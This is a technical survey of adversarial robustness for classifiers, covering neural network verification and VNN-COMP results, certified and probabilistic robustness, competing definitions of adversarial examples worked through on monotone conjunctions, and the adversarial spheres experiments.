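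A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the bounds were too loose for a proof and that the search for a counterexample, if there was one, found none. This is not evidence against the classifier, because a verifier that used only the first set of ranges above would return "unknown" for an x at which the network is robust. For a ReLU network, enough splitting would in principle always produce a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU, so many attempts run out of time.

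### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned none for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won. It had also won the previous year, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

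Many of the problems had nothing to do with pictures. They concerned aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or database software. Among the image problems were these:

| Images | Networks | Permitted change | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two small vision transformers | 1/255 per value | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | Six networks trained to be easy to certify | 2/255 or 8/255 (CIFAR-10), 1/255 (TinyImageNet) | 60 |
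| German traffic signs | Three networks with mostly binary weights | 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 per value | 45 |
| ImageNet | One network with 138 million parameters | From a single pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 |
| Indoor objects | Two types of convolutional network | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 100 |

The radii for the traffic signs have no stated unit. They are presumably in grey levels, because on a scale from 0 to 1 even the smallest radius would cover every possible image.

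These results rank verifiers but are weak evidence of how robust the networks are. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's organisers first removed every CIFAR-10 image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, and then every image that a basic bounding method could already certify. The share of the remaining images that are proved robust is therefore not an estimate for photographs in general.

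A separate test of the six networks trained for certification does provide such estimates. It used α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on untouched images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
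| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy counts every timeout as a failure, which matters most in the first two rows. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62 per cent. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may therefore mean only that it is harder to verify, not that it is less robust.

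At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is less than half the leading adversarially trained classifier's 75.28 per cent accuracy under attack. The certified networks are different from that classifier, and training for certification has already greatly reduced their accuracy on unperturbed images, so loose bounds can't explain the whole gap. Overlap between the classes also limits how high certified accuracy can go.

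A certificate can also be wrong because of the program that issues it. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary may get a different label on a particular machine than it does in the proof. In 2026 the competition's organisers stopped penalising a tool's proof when another tool's counterexample satisfied the property only approximately. Some tools did not always try to produce a proof. SobolBox, for example, could report that a property held after sampling the outputs, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". To catch mistakes, the competition included problems with known answers and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

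### What the proof leaves out

Even a flawless certificate proves only that F doesn't change its label in a neighbourhood of x. It doesn't prove that the label is right, or that the true label is the same throughout the neighbourhood. The one-dimensional classifier that Izza and Marques-Silva use as their running example illustrates this. Its training data are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. Standard software fitted a linear classifier that switches from label 0 to label 1 at about 0.6946, so it labels all five points correctly.

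By the formula for linear classifiers, the certified radius at 0.4 is 0.2946. Suppose the true label changes at 0.55, halfway between the two groups. The certificate at 0.4 is still valid, but it covers the inputs from 0.55 to 0.69, where F outputs 0 and the true label is 1. The true label changes within this radius of 0.4, so F is constant there only because it is wrong on part of the neighbourhood. The same thing can happen with images, as with a certified digit classifier that disagrees with human readers.

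At 0.7, by contrast, the certified radius is only 0.0054. This small radius correctly indicates that F's boundary lies much too close to the training point. A larger certified radius is better only up to the distance at which the true label changes.

### Robustness everywhere, and the objection to sampling

Certificates for specific images don't establish robustness at any others. Global robustness aims to cover all inputs. Its strict form requires F(x) = F(z) for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, but on a connected input space only a constant function satisfies this. Izza and Marques-Silva survey several weaker versions.

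Katz and colleagues (2017), who developed the verifier Reluplex, required only that the outputs for x and z differ by at most some tolerance δ. The linear classifier with weights 2 and −1 meets this requirement everywhere for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, since no permitted change moves its score by more than 0.3. But near the boundary, a permitted change can move the score from 0.1 to −0.1, which flips the label. Izza and Marques-Silva also object that a small difference in the output can mean a different class.

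Leino and colleagues (2021) instead let the classifier abstain. If the same linear classifier abstains whenever its score is between −0.3 and 0.3, then no input that gets a label is within 0.1 of an input with the opposite label. Any path from one class to the other must cross the strip where the classifier abstains, so the proof about constant functions does not apply to this version. However, the classifier is useless in that strip. Other researchers restrict the claim to a finite set of points or to chosen regions, which again leaves open what happens elsewhere.

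Izza and Marques-Silva argue that certifying sampled points is misguided because strict global robustness fails. In their view, a classifier wrongly passes if the sample misses the inputs where the label changes, and fails if the sample includes one. They write of VNN-COMP that "any results indicating that NNs are robust are necessarily incorrect". The 2023 version of their paper calls certification efforts "necessarily futile", while the 2025 version says more cautiously that they "can be ineffective".

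They tested the argument by giving a verifier two copies of a network and asking for any two inputs within ε that get different labels. The verifier found such a pair in 1.8 seconds for a fully connected MNIST network with ε = 0.001 and in 50.6 seconds for a similar traffic-sign network, but it timed out after an hour on two convolutional networks. The theorem already guaranteed that these pairs exist. The search could return any pixel values, so the pairs need not look like digits or traffic signs and do not show that the networks fail on pictures anyone would submit.

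The criticism is right about a claim that covers all inputs, but the competition's individual results don't cover all inputs. In the one-dimensional example, F is constant within 0.005 of 0.7, whatever happens at 0.6946. Izza and Marques-Silva also interpret the usual definition of certified robustness more strictly than its wording requires. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ask for a guarantee within "some set around" any input x, and this set may shrink as x approaches the decision boundary. A linear classifier is robust within a positive radius of every input except those exactly on the boundary.

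Another reply is that if the test images are a random sample of those the classifier will receive, certified accuracy on the sample estimates the share of future images that a verifier could certify. With 10,000 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the error below 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and accept that such claims can hold with a stated probability. They object that researchers must infer the distribution of inputs from a tiny fraction of the possible ones, that unlikely inputs can still occur, and that verifiers treat every input in a neighbourhood as possible. The first two objections are serious for a camera that will record new weather or new objects. They make the estimate less useful, but not meaningless.

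An operator can also run the verifier on each image as it arrives, including images that were not listed in advance. If F is constant around an image, that image cannot be an adversarial example, because the original would lie in the same neighbourhood and get the same label. The check takes almost no time for a linear classifier, but for the networks in the table above it may run for 1,000 seconds and end without an answer.

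### What share of the neighbourhood keeps the label?

F is not locally robust at x if it gives even one z in the neighbourhood of x a different label. Probabilistic robustness replaces this yes-or-no property with a proportion. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines it as the probability that F gives x + δ the correct label of x, where δ is a random change of limited size.

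The linear classifier with weights 2 and −1 has a certified radius of 0.3 at x = (0.6, 0.3). At the larger radius ε = 0.4, the first input runs from 0.2 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.7 within the valid range, which gives a rectangle with area 0.56. The label changes only in a triangle at one corner, with area 0.0225, so a point drawn uniformly from the rectangle keeps the label about 96 per cent of the time. An attacker would choose a point in the triangle, which random noise would seldom reach.

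Probabilistic and worst-case robustness can differ far more when images have thousands of pixels. Adversarial changes fooled the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues on every picture, but the network made no errors under larger random noise. A high probabilistic score is therefore evidence that a network withstands accidental disturbances, but not that it withstands someone searching for the worst case.

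*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes a single measure for a whole classifier, called tower robustness. It is the probability that F correctly labels a random neighbour of a randomly drawn image, again taking the original image's label as correct. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness, because F is right on the entire neighbourhood of each certified image and may also be right on some or all of the neighbourhoods of the others. If certified accuracy is 60 per cent, and F is right on 90 per cent of the neighbourhood of each remaining image, tower robustness is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96 per cent.

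Since nobody can check a whole neighbourhood by sampling, Mu and Lim test for each image whether the share of wrong labels is at most κ, accepting a risk α of error. If a share q of the images passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α).

By default, κ and α are both 0.1. An image then passes if 22 random neighbours produce no errors, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. The resulting guarantee is weak, because the formula gives at most 73.6 per cent even if every image passes. Higher guarantees require a smaller κ and α, and so more samples.

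On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mu and Lim's highest lower bound was just over 90.6 per cent, for a network trained against random changes with extra weight on the most harmful ones. An adversarially trained network came second with slightly more than 80 per cent, and a network trained for certification had one of the lowest bounds. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 45.8 per cent accuracy at the same radius when an attacker chose the changes.

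*PRBench* (2025) compared 229 models from 13 training methods on seven datasets. It found that adversarial training generally also improves probabilistic robustness (robustness to random changes), but that training for probabilistic robustness does not generally improve robustness to attacks.

The score also depends on which random changes the tester chooses. Zhang and colleagues argue that worst-case attacks are less representative of medical practice than blur or poor lighting. They tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images in nine classes. The smaller network labelled 90.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03 per cent under changes in colour saturation, 66.03 per cent under defocus and 40.20 per cent under motion blur. The larger network scored higher under defocus, at 72.32 per cent, but about the same under motion blur,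 at 40.74 per cent.

In all these tests, the correct answer was the label of the original image. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether a pathologist could still recognise the tissue after blurring. If a pathologist could not, part of the drop to 40 per cent reflects information that the blur removed and that no classifier could have recovered.

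## Three tests for an adversarial example, compared on logical rules

A certificate compares F(z) with F(x), while certified and robust accuracy compare F(z) with f(x). Neither comparison uses f(z), the true label of the altered input. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that there is no universally agreed definition of the risk from such alterations. Diochnos and colleagues name the three possible comparisons and calculate how much their results can differ on a family of simple logical rules.

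- Under the prediction-change test, z counts as adversarial if F(z) ≠ F(x).
- Under the corrupted-instance test, z counts if F(z) ≠ f(x). The classifier's task here is to recover the label of the original from a corrupted copy.
- Under the error-region test, z counts if F(z) ≠ f(z). The error region is the set of all inputs that F mislabels.

Each test yields two measurements. Risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has some adversarial z within the radius ε. Robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest adversarial z, however far away that is.

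| Test | Risk at radius ε | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | Pr[∃ z ∈ B(x, ε): F(z) ≠ F(x)] | E[min d(x, z) over z with F(z) ≠ F(x)] |
| Corrupted-instance | Pr[∃ z ∈ B(x, ε): F(z) ≠ f(x)] | E[min d(x, z) over z with F(z) ≠ f(x)] |
| Error-region | Pr[∃ z ∈ B(x, ε): F(z) ≠ f(z)] | E[min d(x, z) over z with F(z) ≠ f(z)] |

Pr is the probability over a random x, E is the average over x, and ∃ means "there is". If no z meets the condition, the distance is infinite. At radius 0, z can only be x, so the prediction-change risk is 0 and the other two risks equal the ordinary error rate.

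If F labels x correctly, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests agree. If the true label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, the corrupted-instance and error-region tests agree. Diochnos and colleagues call this second condition "truth proximity" (label preservation). When both conditions hold, all three tests agree. Diochnos and colleagues accept both conditions for pictures that look alike to people and that F labels correctly before the change, but not in general.

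### The eight possible outcomes

Suppose there are only two labels, 4 and 9, and the original x is a 4. Then F(x), f(z) and F(z) can take eight combinations of values.

| F(x) | f(z) | F(z) | Outcome | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region | Pure-inputs definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Right at both | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | Adversarial example | yes | yes | yes | yes |
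| 4 | 9 | 4 | Invariance example | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | Justified change of answer | yes | yes | no | no |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | Wrong at x, corrected at z | yes | no | no | no |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | Error already present at x | no | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | Wrong at both, with different answers | yes | no | yes | no |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Wrong at x, right at z | no | yes | no | no |

Each of the three tests flags four outcomes, but they have only one in common, in which F labels x correctly, z has the same true label as x, and F mislabels z. The definition of Eykholt and colleagues flags only this outcome, because it requires F(x), f(x) and f(z) to be equal. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls it a "sensitivity" adversarial example, because F's label changes although the true label does not.

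In an invariance example, the image's true label changes but F's output does not. For instance, the 4 has become a 9 and F still classifies it as a 4. Only the error-region test detects this. If F switches to 9, as with the handwritten 4 whose gap closes, the switch is correct.

When F already mislabels x, an attacker may not need to change x. If F labels the original 4 as a 9, x itself passes the corrupted-instance and error-region tests at distance 0. The prediction-change test does not detect this error, and it counts z as adversarial even if F's prediction changes from wrong to right.

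With more than two labels, all three tests can flag a case that the pure-inputs definition excludes. For example, an attacker may turn a 4 into a 9 that F misclassifies as a 7. The definition excludes this case because the true label has changed.

### Ten yes/no features

Diochnos and colleagues compare the tests on monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" exactly when every feature on a certain list is on. An input is a string of on/off features, all strings are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of features on which they differ. The true rule f and the learned classifier F are both monotone conjunctions.

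With ten on/off features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. The true rule is "features 1 and 2 are on", which holds for 256 of them. The learned rule F is "all ten features are on", which holds for only one of those 256. F is therefore wrong on the other 255, or 24.9 per cent of all inputs.

The average number of features an attacker must flip before z counts as adversarial depends on the test and on which of three kinds of input the attacker starts from.

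**When all ten features are on**, F and f both output "yes". Turning off feature 3 changes F's output to "no", but the correct output is still "yes", so one flip is enough to produce an adversarial example under every test.

**Features 1 and 2 are on, but at least one other is off.** F wrongly outputs "no" on these 255 inputs, so the error-region and corrupted-instance tests need no flips. The prediction-change test requires F to output "yes", which happens only when every feature is on, so the attacker must turn on every feature that is off. Across all 256 inputs with features 1 and 2 on, an average of four of the other eight features are off, which gives 256 × 4 = 1,024 flips in total. All of these flips come from the 255 inputs, because the remaining input has no features off.

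**Feature 1, feature 2 or both are off.** F and f both output "no" on these 768 inputs. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests, the attacker must again make F output "yes" by turning on every feature that is off. Across all 1,024 inputs, 5,120 features are off. Inputs with features 1 and 2 on account for 1,024 of these, so the 768 inputs here need the remaining 4,096 flips in total.

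Under the error-region test, the attacker turns on whichever of features 1 and 2 are off, so that the true label becomes "yes" while F still outputs "no". This takes one flip on each of 512 inputs and two on each of 256, or 1,024 flips in total. On three of these inputs, the other eight features are all on, so the attacker must also turn one of them off to keep F's output at "no", which raises the total to 1,027.

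| Starting inputs | Number | Flips, error-region | Flips, corrupted-instance | Flips, prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 on, another off | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 or 2 off, or both | 768 | 1,027 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | 1,024 | 1,028 | 4,097 | 5,121 |
| Average per input | | 1.004 | 4.001 | 5.001 |

These averages agree with the general results of Diochnos and colleagues, who prove that prediction-change robustness is exactly n/2 + 2^(−n), where n is the number of features in the learned rule. Here that is 5 + 1/1,024. Corrupted-instance robustness also grows with the length of the learned rule, while error-region robustness grows with the length of the shorter of the two rules.

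The risks differ just as much when the attacker has a fixed budget.

| Flips allowed | Error-region risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 25.2% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 33.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robustness averages of 4.001 and 5.001 are misleading because nearly all the flips behind them lead to the input with all ten features on, where F correctly answers "yes". These averages therefore measure how far an attacker must go to reach a correct answer. The average of 1.004 does measure the distance to a mistake, but 1,027 of the 1,028 flips behind it lead to invariance examples, in which the correct answer changes and F's answer does not.

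If every input counts as pure, only one input is a vulnerable starting point under the definition of Eykholt and colleagues, the one with all ten features on. From the other inputs that F labels correctly, an attacker can never make F output "yes" while the correct label remains "no". F looks almost perfectly robust under this definition, although it mislabels a quarter of all inputs.

### The same gap in rules learned from data

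A learner might arrive at a rule that is much too long. Diochnos and colleagues tested an algorithm called FIND-S, which starts with a rule that includes every feature and removes those that are off in at least one "yes" example. They used 100 features, 7,232 training examples and true rules of many lengths. They repeated each experiment 500 times and measured robustness on 10,000 new inputs each time.

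If the true rule has 20 features, only about one random input in a million is a "yes", so the training set almost never contains one. FIND-S then keeps all 100 features. The learned rule has a tiny error rate, because both it and the true rule nearly always output "no". Its robustness is about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests but only about 10 under the error-region test.

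They also tested an algorithm that searches among rules of at most eight features. For the same true rule, all three tests give a robustness of about 4. Turning on the eight listed features makes F output "yes", but the true label usually stays "no" because the true rule requires twenty features. A change in F's output is therefore nearly always a mistake, so the choice of label to compare with F(z) no longer matters much.

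### Why a perfect classifier can look fragile

Suppose training had learned the true rule exactly, so that F = f. No input is then mislabelled, so the error-region risk is 0 at every radius and error-region robustness is infinite. Under the other two tests, an input still counts as adversarial if the perturbation changes its true label.

In the ten-feature example, one flip can change the true answer for all 256 "yes" inputs and for the 512 inputs with exactly one of features 1 and 2 off. The perfect classifier therefore has a risk of 768/1,024, or 75 per cent, under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests. Its robustness is 1.25 flips under both tests, while the faulty rule's is 5.001 under the first and 4.001 under the second.

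| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction-change risk, one flip | Corrupted-instance risk, one flip | Error-region risk, one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| "All ten are on" | 24.9% | 1.1% | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| Always "no" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

On the corrupted-instance test, a classifier that always answers "no" can fail on fewer inputs than the true rule. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a doctoral thesis, proves that this happens for every monotone conjunction when all inputs are equally likely and the attacker can flip one bit. The always-"no" classifier fails only on inputs where the true answer is "yes". The true rule fails on all of those inputs too, because one flip turns each into a "no", and it also fails on every "no" input that is one flip away from a "yes".

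*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case, the parity rule, which labels an instance by whether the number of features that are on in a fixed set is odd or even. Flipping any one feature in the set changes the label, so the correct classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100 per cent at every radius of one or more.

Gourdeau and colleagues call the error-region risk "exact in the ball", because F must equal f exactly throughout the neighbourhood, and the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because F must give the single answer f(x) throughout. In their view, the exact version measures how faithful F is to the truth, and the constant version measures how sensitive F's output is to corrupted inputs. They prefer the exact version. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*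 (2022) also favours the exact version for problems where many inputs lie near the true boundary, but notes that the constant version is more widely used.

### Counting only the damage an attacker does

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, deal with the perfect classifier by tightening the definition. They compare F with a reference classifier f, such as human vision. Their label conditions for an adversarial change are F(x) = f(x) = f(z) and F(z) ≠ f(x), the same conditions that Eykholt and colleagues used a year later.

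Diochnos and colleagues describe this definition more loosely, as requiring F(z) to differ from both f(x) and f(z). That description would also include errors already present at x. They do add that Suggala and colleagues subtract the original risk, and the subtraction removes those errors. The adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues is the average over x of

max over z ∈ B(x, ε) with f(z) = f(x) of ( 1[F(z) ≠ f(x)] − 1[F(x) ≠ f(x)] ),

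where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If F already mislabels x, the second term is 1 and the attacker can gain nothing.

The true rule has zero adversarial risk under this formula, but so does a classifier that always outputs "no". Suggala and colleagues therefore minimise the ordinary error plus λ times the adversarial risk, where λ sets the weight on robustness. In the ten-feature example with one flip and λ = 1, this sum is 0 for the true rule and 0.25 for both the learned rule and the constant classifier.

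If we drop the condition f(z) = f(x) from the formula, the truth scores 0.75 and the constant classifier still scores 0.25. A training procedure that minimised this sum would select the constant classifier. Suggala and colleagues argue that some reported trade-offs between accuracy and robustness arise because the definition without this condition penalises a classifier for following a real change in the label. They prove that dropping the condition is safe if the true label almost never changes within ε of an input. Their result concerns the best of all possible classifiers, so a trade-off could still occur when the training data or the available family of classifiers is limited.

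### What each test requires us to know

The prediction-change test needs no true labels, so a verifier can apply it to any picture. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) extends the test to randomised classifiers by requiring the output probabilities at x and z to be close. The extended test is formally equivalent to differential privacy, which requires a program to produce nearly indistinguishable outputs from two databases that differ in one record.

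The corrupted-instance test requires only the label that comes with each image in a dataset. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, choose it because they want to measure how well a network performs. They reject the prediction-change test for this purpose because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would have no adversarial examples under it. They also observe that the error-region test usually can't be measured, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. The corrupted-instance test also still makes sense when some inputs have no single true label.

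This test can flag a z that the classifier labels correctly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) raise this objection in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, but they accept that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. This is true only while the radius is too small for a perturbation to change the true label.

Of the three tests, only the error-region test ensures both that every adversarial z is misclassified and that a perfect classifier always passes. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default and distinguish what we want to measure from how we estimate it. On this view, the other two tests are approximations for use when f(z) is unavailable.

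Sometimes we can get f(z) by asking an expert. In the ten-feature example, we could start from the all-on input, turn off each feature on its own, and ask for the true label. The expert would answer "no" for features 1 and 2 and "yes" for the other eight, so ten questions would reveal the rule. For photographs, an expert can check the few altered pictures that an attack returns. But attacks usually search for pictures that change F's output, and that kind of search will miss invariance examples, which leave the output unchanged.

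Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate a deeper difficulty with the error-region test using two features that always agree in the data. The true rule might be "feature 1 is on" or "feature 2 is on", and we can't learn which from any number of examples. If an attacker flips one of the two features, the two rules give different labels, so F's answer is wrong under one of them. F's error-region risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100 per cent.

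If we add a third feature that always agrees with the other two, and F takes a majority vote, flipping one feature never changes F's output, so its corrupted-instance risk is 0. But if the true label depends only on whether feature 1 is on, flipping feature 1 changes the true label but not F's output, so the error-region risk is 100 per cent. Whether F is robust therefore depends on the correct labels for inputs whose features disagree, and the data contain no such inputs.

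Gourdeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a learner sees only random labelled examples and must succeed on every distribution of inputs, it can achieve low error-region risk from a reasonable number of examples only when the set of possible true rules is trivial, meaning it contains just one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input. This holds even if the attacker can make only one flip. But when all inputs are equally likely, a reasonable number of examples is enough to achieve low error-region risk on monotone conjunctions, provided the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features.

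### Relevant and irrelevant perturbations

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) classifies the perturbations themselves, calling a perturbation relevant if it changes the input's true label and irrelevant otherwise. In the ten-feature example, flipping feature 1 is relevant when feature 2 is on, and flipping feature 3 is always irrelevant. Size is not part of the definition, so a small perturbation can be relevant and a large one irrelevant. In these terms, label preservation is the assumption that every perturbation within the radius is irrelevant.

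Liu keeps all three tests but mostly works with the prediction-change and corrupted-instance versions, because the true labels of perturbed inputs are usually out of reach. Liu also relates the two versions by a formula for a perturbation that is fixed in advance for each input. Let A be the accuracy of F on the original inputs and S the share of inputs on which F keeps its answer. The share of perturbed inputs that receive the original's true label is then

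A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S).

The first term covers inputs that F classified correctly and whose classification stayed the same, and the second covers inputs that F misclassified and whose classification changed. With A = 0.9 and S = 0.8, the result is 0.74. If S is below one half, raising A lowers the result, and Liu infers that more training will not help a classifier that is already unstable.

Liu assumes only that each label is equally common among F's answers and among the true labels, but the formula needs stronger assumptions. For example, if 100 inputs are split evenly between two labels, F mislabels five of each, and the perturbation changes F's answer on exactly those ten, then A and S are both 0.9. F labels every perturbed input correctly, but the formula gives 0.82. The formula holds for two labels if F's errors are statistically independent of its changes of answer, but a perturbation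 may well have the most effect on inputs that are hard to classify. With three or more labels, F can also change from one wrong answer to another.

### The test used in learning theory in 2026

Recent work on how many examples a robust learner needs uses the corrupted-instance test. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, let U(x) be any set of permitted alterations of x, such as an epsilon-neighbourhood. Given an example x with label y, they count an error if some z in U(x) has F(z) ≠ y, whatever the true label of z is.

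Under this test they find that robustness requires no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Let d be the VC dimension of a family of two-label rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some rule in the family has zero robust error, a number of examples proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / η

is enough to bring the robust error down to η with probability at least 1 − δ. Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with d. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reached this result slightly earlier by a different technique.

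Their learner repeatedly draws a random half of the examples, finds the rule with the fewest robust errors on that half, and lets all these rules vote on each new input. The proof uses the fact that a rule with no robust errors on an example (x, y) must answer y on all of U(x), so one label gives the required answer for every alteration of x. Under the error-region test, the label of x does not determine the label of an alteration z, so the result does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues.

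When no rule in the family has zero robust error, Hanneke and Shaeiri guarantee only that the learner comes close to the best rule in the family, and the learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/η² instead of 1/η. The ten-feature problem with one flip is such a case, since inputs with opposite true labels can be a single flip apart. Among the 1,023 possible conjunctions of one or more features, "all ten are on" has the lowest risk by the corrupted-instance test, at 25.2 per cent, while the true rule has a risk of 75 per cent. A learner can therefore meet the guarantee with a rule that mislabels a quarter of the unaltered inputs.

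## Two concentric spheres, where every true label is known

The error-region test requires the true label of the altered input, which nobody has for most photographs. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on an artificial problem where that label is always available. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin. The inner sphere has radius 1, the outer sphere has radius 1.3, and a point's label is the sphere it lies on. To generate each example, they drew 500 coordinates from a normal distribution, rescaled them so that the point was at distance 1 from the origin, and multiplied them by 1.3 half of the time.

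The two classes are 0.3 apart at their closest. Points between the spheres have no label, so the set X of classifiable inputs consists of two separate pieces, and the proof that a classifier robust everywhere must be constant does not apply. The ground truth is robust at every input in X for any radius below 0.3. A simple rule classifies every input correctly by comparing its distance from the center with 1.15. No change smaller than 0.15 to a point on either sphere can alter this classifier's answer.

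### A network with no observed errors

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two 1,000-unit hidden layers on 50 million points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it labelled all of them correctly. Its error rate on the inner sphere was therefore below about 3 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence.

To look for errors near a point x, they used projected gradient descent with a different projection. After each step of size 0.01, they rescaled the point to its original length, which put it back on its own sphere. They stopped at the first error or after 1,000 steps. Every point z on this path has the same true label as x, however far the search travels, so if F labels x correctly and labels z differently, F misclassifies z.

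The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. The true mean distance to the nearest error may be smaller, because the search can miss that error.

These errors lie on the same sphere as the training data, which contradicts an explanation popular at the time, that adversarial examples lie outside the set of natural inputs. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the trained networks. With 100, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7.

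### Wrong coefficients, right answers

A simpler network shows how a classifier can pass 20 million tests and still have errors nearby. It squares its intermediate values, and after a rotation of the input its calculation amounts to

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀².

It classifies a point as "outer" if the total exceeds 1. This rule is correct on both spheres exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

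With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range and the network had no adversarial examples. With only one million, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another.)

The wrong coefficients offset each other. Suppose half of them are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, all outside the correct range. A random inner point has about half of its squared length in each half of the coordinates, so its total is about 0.8 and the network correctly classifies it as inner. A random outer point has a total of about 1.69 × 0.8, or 1.35, so the network classifies it correctly too. But an inner point with more than five-sixths of its squared length in the second half of the coordinates has a total above 1, so the network misclassifies it. Random points are almost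 never this unbalanced, though an attacker can reach such a point from a typical inner point by moving about 0.36 along the sphere.

More training does not necessarily remove such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network with all its coefficients in the correct range, further training lowered the average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss depends almost entirely on the scores of typical points, so training can lower it while creating errors on very rare ones.

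Gilmer and colleagues estimate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62 per cent of the coordinates and still make only about one error in 10¹⁴. An attacker could then enlarge the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it reached the outer sphere, producing an invariance example. For a typical point, this takes a change of about 0.36, slightly more than the gap between the spheres. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* uses the spheres to construct such examples.

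### Why a small set of errors is near almost every point

Let E be the set of inner-sphere points that F mislabels, and let μ be the share of the inner sphere that E covers. Gilmer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to E. The argument for n = 500 and μ = 1 per cent is as follows.

1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/500 on average. A single coordinate of a random point therefore follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction we call north, nearly all points lie close to the equator.
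2. Suppose the errors form a cap around the north pole, made up of all points whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold. To cover 1 per cent of the sphere, the cap must start 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104.
3. A point on the equator is then only about 0.104 away from the cap, and so is the average point.
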